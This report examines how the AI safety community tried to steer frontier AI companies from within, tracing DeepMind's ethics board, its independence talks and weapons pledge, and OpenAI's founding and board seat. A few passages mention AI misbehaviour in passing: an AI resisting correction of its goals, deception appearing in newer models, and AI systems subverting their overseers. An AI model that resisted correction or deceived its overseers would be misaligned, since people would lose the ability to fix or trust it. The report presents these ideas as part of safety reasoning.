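# What the AI Safety Community Gained by Founding, Funding and Joining Frontier AI Companies

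## What was the bet on insider influence?

Since about 2010, a loose network of researchers, funders and organisers known as the AI safety community has worked to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Members of this community helped to found, finance, staff and advise frontier AI companies (also called laboratories), which train the most capable general AI models of their time. The most important here are DeepMind in London, which Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. The people involved expected their presence to give them a say over how the technology turned out, and this report calls that approach the insider strategy.

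The community has no formal membership, but many people in it have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the two as deeply entangled, with shared donors and conferences. It also describes AI safety as a field that for years did most of its work in closed-door conversations between researchers, executives and policymakers. Others came through the rationalist forums, online communities devoted to clear reasoning, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had long warned about machine intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the same concerns to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

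### The worry

The concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a 2017 talk on a funder's plans for the field, Dewey expected AI to have an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. Most people in the community accept that AGI could do enormous good, but they doubt that its makers will know how to make it reliably pursue what they intend, which is the problem of alignment.

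The blogger Scott Alexander described in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) why it is hard to make AI safe. Computers do what programmers tell them to do, which is often not what the programmers meant. Google's engineers spent years refining Google Maps, and tens of millions of people used it daily, but it still sometimes sent a driver towards a cliff. Google could fix that with a patch, but an AI more capable than its makers might not accept one. A system built to pursue a goal has a reason to resist having the goal replaced, even if it understands that the goal was a mistake. The makers can't rely on testing a weaker version first, because a stronger one has many more ways to cause trouble. On this view, the safety work has to come before the powerful system, and a developer in a hurry is dangerous even if its intentions are good.

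Many people who believed this campaigned against building AGI at all, did research at universities, or lobbied for laws. Those who chose the insider strategy sought influence inside the companies building it.

### Four ways in

Seven employees left OpenAI in 2021, in a split related to differing views on safety, and founded Anthropic, according to a note to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

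A funder could gain a board seat through a grant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI in the grant explained in *OpenAI general support*, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

Far more people took jobs at these companies. Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI as a safety researcher when the writer Ben Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in 2017. Hoffman called him one of the most careful safety thinkers he knew.

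The last way to gain influence was to advise or persuade the people in charge. The best-known case is Elon Musk. According to Hoffman, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments convinced Musk that the danger was serious. But Musk drew his own conclusion about what to do, and co-founded OpenAI.

These routes give people different powers. A founder can write the company's legal structure, and a director has a vote. An employee has skills the company wants, knows what is going on, and can leave. An adviser has influence only if the leader is willing to listen.

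### The argument, and what it predicts

People in the community rarely wrote the strategy down as a formal argument, but its premises recur often enough to reconstruct:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not safety-minded people take part.
2. A few companies will decide how it is built.
3. People who arrive early shape the culture and the rules of those companies.
4. Good safety research needs access to the most capable models.

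So, the reasoning goes, a person who wants AGI to go well should be inside one of those companies. Each premise can be tested against more than a decade of history.

One argument for joining the companies was that AGI is coming anyway. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed it in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He traced much of the disagreement about joining to people's estimates of the danger. Those who expect catastrophe and see no hope in alignment research want an indefinite pause. Those who think that nobody can stop the technology, and that humanity will probably get through, want to improve the odds from inside the companies. If AGI was coming anyway, removing any one safety-minded founder or funder should have changed little, because the same money and talent would have built much the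 same systems at about the same time. But if each new company attracted fresh capital and made its rivals hurry, the participants helped to create the inevitability they cited. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, worried about this effect, in which everybody reasons that somebody is going to build AGI, that they are better than the others, and that they therefore need to win.

The claim about a few companies predicts that a small group of leaders, rather than regulators, customers or investors, will decide how the most capable models are trained and released. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours counted four leaders (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic), with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The safety-minded company also has to stay among the leaders, because most of the ways 80,000 Hours hoped it might do good, from setting an example to warning governments credibly, work better from the cutting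 edge. To stay there, it must keep building more powerful systems, which 80,000 Hours called a tightrope.

If early arrivals really did shape the rules, those rules should keep their force once obeying them becomes expensive, and after the people who wrote them have left. Companies with many early safety people should also behave differently from companies with few. There is some support for the view that practices spread. 80,000 Hours thought that Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework (published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards), had influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year. But it also noted that all the companies face the same huge commercial pressure to develop more powerful AI quickly, and that this will make them behave more alike. If commercial pressure proves stronger than early influence, who founded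 a company should matter less and less.

The premise about research access has the most concrete support. Staff at a frontier company can use stronger models, more computing power, more experimental infrastructure and better-informed colleagues than outsiders. Todd added that a safety technique helps little until someone works out the details of putting it into the product. But he named a counterexample, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped to pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their overseers. Labenz suggested that alignment work depends on the newest models, because troubling behaviour such as deception can appear abruptly from one generation to the next. In his view, interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, is still so immature that researchers can make progress on models anyone can download. If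 access matters as much as the premise requires, the most important safety results should come from inside the companies or from outsiders with special access.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if insiders also do more good than the harm they cause by speeding up the build-up, and keep the views they joined with. 80,000 Hours judged that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress towards the systems it fears. Some of the people it consulted warned that employees' views drift towards those of their colleagues for reasons they would not endorse, and high pay makes it harder to leave.

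Labenz attributed a more modest version of the strategy, called "ten people on the inside", to Redwood Research. Even if a company is careless and will remain so, a handful of staff who care about safety could put the first, easiest safeguards in place. These may improve safety a good deal, even if they fall far short of what the danger calls for. The staff could also raise the alarm if something got badly out of hand. They wouldn't have to change the company's culture, but they would have to tolerate working where they disagree with the mission. Todd thought few people could do that. He said most last a couple of years, and that pretty much everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had quit.

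### The advice that sent people in

Much of the effort to get people into AI companies ran through 80,000 Hours, which grew out of a 2010 talk at Oxford. Todd wrote a short call to action on AI in 2016. A year later the organisation published a guide to careers in AI policy by Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its introduction to the podcast episode *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, 80,000 Hours recommended as essential, alongside the guide, an interview on technical safety with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later Anthropic's chief executive. Another episode included Jan Leike's advice on how to join him as a researcher at DeepMind: take a degree in computer science and mathematics, publish a paper, do a doctorate under a supervisor who has time to spare, go to the top conferences, and then "get yourself hired".

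By June 2023, 80,000 Hours had a full review of the question, *Should you work at a leading AI company?* The version still online in May 2024 listed among the advantages the possibility of shaping a company's approach to governance, security and standards, which sums up the insider strategy.

The August 2024 revision does not include the line. Instead, 80,000 Hours wrote that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it could be a bonus. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". It still considered technical safety, security and some governance roles among the best it knew of. It told readers to avoid most others, including sales, communications, fundraising and work on making models more powerful, unless they trusted the leadership enough to feel "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It also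 rejected the common excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it judges best, so if the work is harmful, that candidate will do more harm than the replacement would have done.

The revised text cites the board's failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 and the resignation of senior safety staff in 2024. Some readers wanted more, including a forum writer called Raemon, who argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (July 2024) that groups tied to effective altruism should stop sending OpenAI free resources.

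80,000 Hours disclosed that Karnofsky, who gave this advice, had co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The people weighing the insider strategy were thus often close to the people carrying it out. These ties don't make the guidance wrong, and it became less favourable to the companies over time.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved again, and advice that began with how to get hired now dealt in good part with what people can do after they resign. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that people should distrust their own motives if they conclude that the most useful job in the world happens to be a famous and highly paid one, and that he wanted anyone going in to have a concrete plan. He also found the prospect of companies with no worried people in them "pretty scary". In October 2026, 80,000 Hours'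 *What should you do next?* told existing staff that they have influence that "may disappear soon" and urged them to use it. One of its three examples from OpenAI concerns employees who objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group.

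### The early objections

The doubts date from OpenAI's founding. In December 2015, its founders announced it as a nonprofit that would share its work with everyone, so that no single company would control a superhuman AI. Within days, Alexander argued that they were worried about the wrong danger. They were asking what would happen if someone malicious got hold of a powerful AI, when he thought the harder problem was whether anybody could control one.

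He proposed a race between two other characters: Dr Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests is faster. The hope had always been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr Good, making the race unfair. But if Dr Good publishes each advance, Dr Amoral can download the plans and turn on the AI without testing it. Dr Good then loses the advantage of having the best researchers, and how fast everyone moves depends on the most careless person in the world.

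The argument against openness assumes, as Alexander acknowledged, that AI will go from feeble to superhuman in a very short time (a "hard takeoff") and that it will be difficult to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, spreading the technology widely makes sense. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, granted in a message quoted by Willison (2024) that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous builder in a hard takeoff. He said that the company should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Safety researchers also disagreed about openness, as Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI*. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), found its short-term effects mostly beneficial and its longer-term effects complex.

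OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable models, so Alexander's narrower complaint no longer applies. His other fear, about competition, has held up better. People in the field had told him that competition was heating up, and he read the founding of OpenAI as a desperate move by people who could no longer expect to be both careful and first.

In 2017, Hoffman criticized Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI on different grounds depending on whether OpenAI's research leads towards superintelligence. If it does, a credible rival to DeepMind makes an arms race more likely and takes away the comfortable lead that might have let DeepMind stop and check its work. If it doesn't, OpenAI draws funds, talent and public attention away from groups working on alignment itself. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined. Hoffman thought the second case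 was more likely, but later events made the first case, and the charge that the strategy sped up the race, the one worth arguing about.

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) also quotes Open Philanthropy's reason for the grant. The case for it "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all a role in OpenAI's approach to safety. Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI was short of money, so by its own reasoning the grant was a good one only if it brought real influence.

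The unease never went away. In a survey of safety experts that Transformer quoted, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

### What should count as influence

Defenders and critics of the bet can both find anecdotes to support their view. Defenders point to safety teams, published policies and computing power set aside for alignment research. Critics worry that safety work improves a company's image while development goes on at full speed, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls "safetywashing". A claim of insider influence has to pass four tests to distinguish real influence from safetywashing.

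Insider influence produced a result only if it changed a company's decision, so that the company did something it would not otherwise have done, or refrained from something it would have done. A board seat, a job title, a sympathetic chief executive or a conversation is only a means of influence.

The company gave up money, time, a product or a deal to make the change, or fell behind a competitor because of it. Even without insiders, companies would probably have adopted safety measures that also make a product sell better. 80,000 Hours similarly advises job-seekers to look for big expenditures and other costly investments instead of company statements, and Todd suggested asking in each case whether the company made the hard decision.

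The third test is whether it lasted. A promise can pass the first two tests on the day it is announced and never be kept. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, but the team never received it, according to reports that 80,000 Hours cites.

A change in a company's behavior is evidence of insider influence only if outside pressure does not explain it better. Laws, lawsuits, customers, journalists and rivals also change what companies do, so insiders deserve credit only for their counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

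This last test is the hardest to apply, and it is especially hard on the defenders. In a forum discussion of the OpenAI grant, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter wrote that it is "pretty tough" to establish counterfactual influence on any board, and described Karnofsky as "holding space" for safety concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. That may well have mattered. A director who talks colleagues out of a bad idea over dinner leaves no record, and confidentiality hides much of the rest, so the lack of proof doesn't mean there was no influence. But the funders and founders knowingly helped build the thing they feared in exchange for a hoped-for benefit, so their side has the burden of showing that the benefit arrived.

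## What did safety-minded founders and investors obtain at DeepMind?

DeepMind is the longest-running test of the insider strategy, because one of its founders, Shane Legg, feared AGI before the company existed. Legg, a computer scientist, wrote his doctorate on how to define and measure machine intelligence. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by Richard Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's safety team, describes Legg as an early user of the rationalist forum LessWrong who gave talks warning about AGI. In a 2011 interview on that forum, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

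By then Legg had already started DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman, a former activist and policy adviser. The three founded it in 2010 with the open aim of building AGI. The worry about AGI therefore came from Legg himself, which limits how much credit the investors can take for it.

### What the investors wanted

In 2010, few investors would fund an attempt to build AGI. Legg and Hassabis looked for one who would at that year's Singularity Summit, where they both spoke. The summit was a conference on superhuman AI run by the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the institute's main donors. Hassabis caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first large backer.

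Elon Musk invested in DeepMind later. According to a profile by the private bank LGT, he and Hassabis met at the SpaceX rocket factory, where each argued that his own project was the most important in the world. Musk's project was settling other planets, which he saw partly as a refuge in case AI went wrong. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people to Mars. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on developments in AI, which he thought could have a dangerous outcome, and not for the return.

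Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing and was helping to set up research institutes on catastrophic risk. He too saw his stake as a way to be heard on safety by people who might succeed in building AGI. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His signature suggests he wasn't confident that well-meaning founders and shareholders would be enough, though the letter wasn't about DeepMind in particular.

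The investors got information and a hearing, but no say in whom to sell the company to, the most important decision of its early life. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk tried to put together a rival bid with one of Thiel's partners and told Hassabis that Google's Larry Page should not control the future of AI. The founders sold to Google anyway, in January 2014. The price is usually given as $650 million, which ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) attributes to reports at the time, though other reports that month put it as low as $400 million. The sale turned the investors' shares into cash and ended whatever influence the shares had given them.

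The investors' clearest effect was that DeepMind existed, or existed as early as it did. Money for AGI was scarce in 2010, so an investment made more difference then than it would have five years later. But funding a company doesn't necessarily change how it behaves, and someone who fears AGI may see helping to create DeepMind as harmful.

### The ethics board

The founders had more to bargain with than the investors did. They used the sale to ask Google for an independent board to oversee the ethics and safety of their work, and for a promise not to use the technology for military purposes. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board, according to the LessWrong post *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR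 Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it is unusually well informed about his thinking but depends somewhat on his account.

Google's concession was strong on paper. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to his source, it gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google has never published the agreement or named the board's members.

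In practice the board did almost nothing. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a timeline by the researcher Andreas Kirsch, which records one informal meeting in 2015, after which Google and DeepMind effectively abandoned the idea. Musk hosted that meeting at SpaceX. Later that year he went from overseeing DeepMind to competing with it when he co-founded OpenAI, in part because he did not trust Google and Hassabis with AGI. Such boards faced a practical difficulty, because the outsiders who in 2015 knew and cared enough about AGI to oversee a laboratory were often the same people who might want to start one.

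The ethics board fails the first of the tests set out earlier, because nobody has pointed to a project that it stopped, delayed or altered. It has not met for a decade, so it is in no position to take control of anything. A defender could answer that its real work was due to begin only when AGI was near, and that a dormant agreement can still bind. That would be a good answer if the board had kept its members, met from time to time and known what DeepMind was building.

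### The bid for independence

After the ethics board failed, the founders spent years trying to move DeepMind into a legal structure that Google would not fully control. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had considered, among other ideas, a structure used by nonprofit groups, reasoning that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, the founders told employees that DeepMind would separate from Google and become a "global interest company".

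DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. Olson also reported that a review council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work, although the founders had originally asked for outside oversight of Google.

Google had good reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind, covered its heavy losses for years, and owned the computers its researchers used to train models. The founders could threaten to leave, but they couldn't take the hardware with them, and by 2021 it was becoming clear that AGI would need a lot of it. They had the most bargaining power in January 2014, before they signed, and a promise to settle the details later became less valuable each year.

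Critics dislike the lesson Hassabis drew from this. In remarks that Kirsch quotes, he said he had decided to redirect the energy spent on a "trustless" negotiation, which sought arrangements that would hold even if the parties did not trust each other, into building real trust with Google's leaders. He also said that "safety isn't about governance structures". OpenAI's experience gives this view some support, because its board could not keep its chief executive out after removing him in 2023, despite the company's elaborate governance structure. But trust between executives lasts only while they keep their jobs and their interests stay aligned, and outsiders cannot check it.

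### From research laboratory to product division

For years DeepMind's distance from Google's products gave it some of the freedom it had failed to secure legally. Its researchers published papers and played games against grandmasters, and Google asked them for little revenue. This ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Book review* reports that AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then, and quotes Mallaby's conclusion that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime", and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

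In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. The merger gave him more people, computing power and standing, but ended most of DeepMind's remaining separation from the rest of Google. By May 2026, according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, the AI race had pushed the division into a central product role. Google had also reorganised DeepMind's leadership by then to turn research into products faster.

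One can read the merger as a success for the insider strategy, because it put a man who takes the risk from AGI seriously in charge of all of Google's most advanced AI work, including work started by people without that concern. But Google gave him the job because it had fallen behind a rival, and his task was to catch up.

Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind for a little over three years. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he would hand over day-to-day control and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early days, took over development of Google's Gemini models and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, Pichai told staff that the new role would let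 Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI, and that he would keep advising on models and research. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change in the context of model delays and a series of senior departures.

Hassabis may well have wanted this, since he wrote that he needed "time and space" to think about the big picture. But his power over what Google trains and releases is now closer to an adviser's than a manager's, and depends on whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu listen.

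### Legg's two teams

Legg instead tried to influence DeepMind through the teams he started there. He had recently founded two when Ngo arrived in 2018. The technical AGI safety team worked on alignment, while the AGI team, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team", tried to build AGI. Ngo recalls that both stood out at DeepMind for taking AGI seriously, and that both had trouble recruiting as a result. The safety team mostly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background, and the AGI team had plenty of engineers but few research scientists.

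The AGI team trained AIs to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds. One project, Gaia, was a huge game world in which agents would hunt and eat each other, and perhaps become intelligent much as animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. DeepMind's later push into language models owed more to Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came from OpenAI.

Legg evidently thought that if AGI was coming, someone who understood the danger should work on safety and also know how AGI was built, so he saw no contradiction in running both teams. Ngo sees this as a central example of a self-defeating safety strategy, since Legg was warning about AGI while speeding up its development.

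Ngo also says that by the time he arrived, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg "seemed to be somewhat sidelined". This is one former employee's impression, and Ngo has since become a severe critic of the whole field, so it deserves limited weight. Google DeepMind has more recently described an internal AGI Safety Council headed by Legg, which suggests that he regained some standing, though the role may be little more than a title. But his case shows that a founder can keep his position, his convictions and his own team, and still not decide what the company does.

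The safety team has proved more durable than anything else the founders set up. It survived the end of the independence talks and the merger with Google Brain, and its staff have had access to models that outsiders could not study. Whether it changed Google's decisions is harder to say. A safety team that does good research without delaying a product costs a company of Google's size very little, and rivals with quite different founders have set up similar teams. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's safety framework, a more direct attempt to tie research on danger to decisions about models.

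### The promise about weapons

Many people in the AI safety community care less about military AI than about AGI escaping human control. But the ban on military use was the most specific thing the founders asked for in 2014, and what happened to it shows how well a condition of sale binds the buyer.

At first the restriction on military use appeared to hold. In 2018 Google published AI Principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The same year Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. But the founders can't take all the credit for the principles. Google wrote them after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and most of those employees had nothing to do with DeepMind or with fears about AGI.

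In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. In 2026 Google signed a contract that, by Mowshowitz's account, lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who resigned over the contract, says he appealed directly to Hassabis while Google was still deciding. Hassabis told him to send his proposal to two senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, neglected it until Google had signed.

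Hassabis maintains that the company's principles have not changed. Turner replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the post removing the weapons ban. Mowshowitz would have forgiven Hassabis if Pichai had overruled him, but adds that this would have shown that the strategy of steering Google from within was failing. Hassabis may also have changed his mind because the world became more dangerous, which would be a respectable reason. But an independent board would have made Google explain that reason to someone outside the company.

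### What Hassabis says about pace

Hassabis became more outspoken about the danger as the formal safeguards fell away. In January 2026 he told Albergotti that "it may be a good thing" that AI was not advancing faster (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). A shortage of memory chips and a decline in open research were slowing it down, not a decision by any company to wait.

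In July, Hassabis went much further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that the technical risks were manageable, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right. He said the field was not doing so because it was locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. He proposed an American standards body, paid for mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would at first share their most capable models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

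Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months laying the groundwork for the watchdog and had briefed the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials. He hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. In September he endorsed an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) quotes him as saying that the essay pointed to the right path, though details still had to be settled.

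Hassabis's position is not entirely consistent. In October, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal interview in which he expected AGI within two or three years and said that the wrong regulation would do more harm than none. This is a second-hand account in Chinese, and he may have meant only the bills then in circulation. Still, if he expects AGI that soon and fears premature rules, there is very little time left in which he would welcome regulation.

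People who share his fears also criticized the proposal. Nate Soares, who heads Yudkowsky's institute, complained that it included no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. Others noticed that testing before release would miss a model that a company used only internally, to build more powerful ones.

Google has not visibly given up anything as a result of these statements. Hassabis wants everybody to slow down together, and he has not said Google will slow down first. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model, due in June, had still not appeared in early August, but ETV Bharat gives no safety reason for the delay. His position is defensible, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a more careless one. But it also means his concern, however sincere, has not yet been tested in a way that would distinguish it from good public relations.

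### Are worried leaders a result in themselves?

Defenders of the bet can accept almost all of this and still call it a success. They argue that the founders didn't need a veto over Google because they had become part of its leadership. Google would have worked on AGI even without DeepMind, since it had started Google Brain in 2011. Because it bought DeepMind, its AI research was run during the years that mattered most by Demis Hassabis, who had thought about the danger for most of his career. He could hire safety researchers without having to justify the need for them. When he tells a government that the technology needs outside testing, officials listen, because he has a Nobel Prize and has built the systems he is warning about. If Google's AI chief had dismissed the danger, as many eminent researchers did in 2014, an American standards body would have had a powerful opponent instead of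 an advocate.

This argument is probably right about hiring and public advocacy, but it is weaker on decisions. The Pentagon contract involved the one issue on which DeepMind's founders had extracted a promise. Yet in Mowshowitz's judgement, the leader who went furthest in opposing the contract was Jeff Dean, a veteran Google engineer who had helped to start Google Brain and whom Google would have employed even if it had never bought DeepMind. Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic when the Pentagon threatened it, though Mowshowitz and Turner both think he could have done more.

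The defence also depends on particular people keeping their jobs. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft, and Hassabis no longer manages Google's models. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside Google can stop a DeepMind project, and nothing in the company's structure requires its next leader to share the founders' fears.

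## What did money and board seats buy at OpenAI?

DeepMind's founders tried to add independent oversight to their company when Google was about to buy it, whereas OpenAI's founders planned OpenAI as a charity before they had hired anyone. People from the AI safety community held seats on OpenAI's board between 2017 and 2023. This gave them a share in a legal power that nobody obtained at DeepMind, because OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

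### How a warning became a company

By 2015 the warnings about AGI had reached people rich enough to act on them. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the change to 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking took up the subject. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico. The institute says that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before then, and that the meeting identified research that might secure AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. Musk backed the institute with $10 million and reportedly left Puerto Rico with the idea of starting a laboratory.

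Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had read Bostrom's book too, and in February 2015 he wrote publicly about the danger of machine intelligence. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

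The community had persuaded Musk and Altman that AGI would determine the future and could be dangerous, but the two men concluded that they had better enter the race before DeepMind won it.

The founders worried a great deal about this rival in their emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, reminded him in September 2017 that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", which they all feared Hassabis might create. Beating DeepMind would not address the problem Alexander had raised, and at least some of the founders knew this. In January 2018 Brockman called for more effort on control, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He made this point in a list of ways to keep the moral high ground, which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

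Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, presented OpenAI's creation as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the AI safety community did not reject the project as a misreading of its ideas.

The early plans for governing OpenAI were ambitious. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people decide difficult questions about the use of the technology. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Ten years later, two state attorneys general were negotiating with OpenAI over much the same power. Altman was less eager for outside rules, at least at first. He was preparing a letter on regulation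 but wanted to get the laboratory going before releasing it.

### A charity that needed billions

Musk thought that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. Actual donations were far smaller. Musk gave less than $45 million and everyone else gave more than $90 million, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024). OpenAI says its founders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power.

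Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a charity might no longer be the right structure, but they disagreed about who would control a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman objected that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and Musk broke off the talks. He left the board in February 2018. That December he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0 per cent, in an email that Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

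The correspondence includes one small sign that safety staff had influence. In January 2018 the founders were considering raising money through an initial coin offering, a sale of cryptocurrency. Altman told Musk that people on the safety team had a lot of concerns about it, and by March OpenAI had abandoned the plan. But Musk had refused to support it because he feared it would hurt OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman wrote that the founders' thinking had moved in the same direction. The safety team's concerns may have contributed to the decision, though OpenAI would probably have dropped the idea anyway.

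### Thirty million dollars and a seat

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant in March 2017, a few months before the argument over control. OpenAI had asked it for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed funding the whole organisation, with a board seat for Karnofsky. OpenAI could therefore spend the $30 million on any of its work, most of which at the time was aimed at advancing the state of the art in AI.

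In return, Karnofsky got access. He planned to visit about once a week, and he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He expected to argue for alignment research, intensive analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy paid so much because it thought that if AI was going to transform the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend heavily for a small chance of a very large effect. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance was very good. Few people outside the field had heard of the company in 2017, and in May 2026 it was worth $852 billion.

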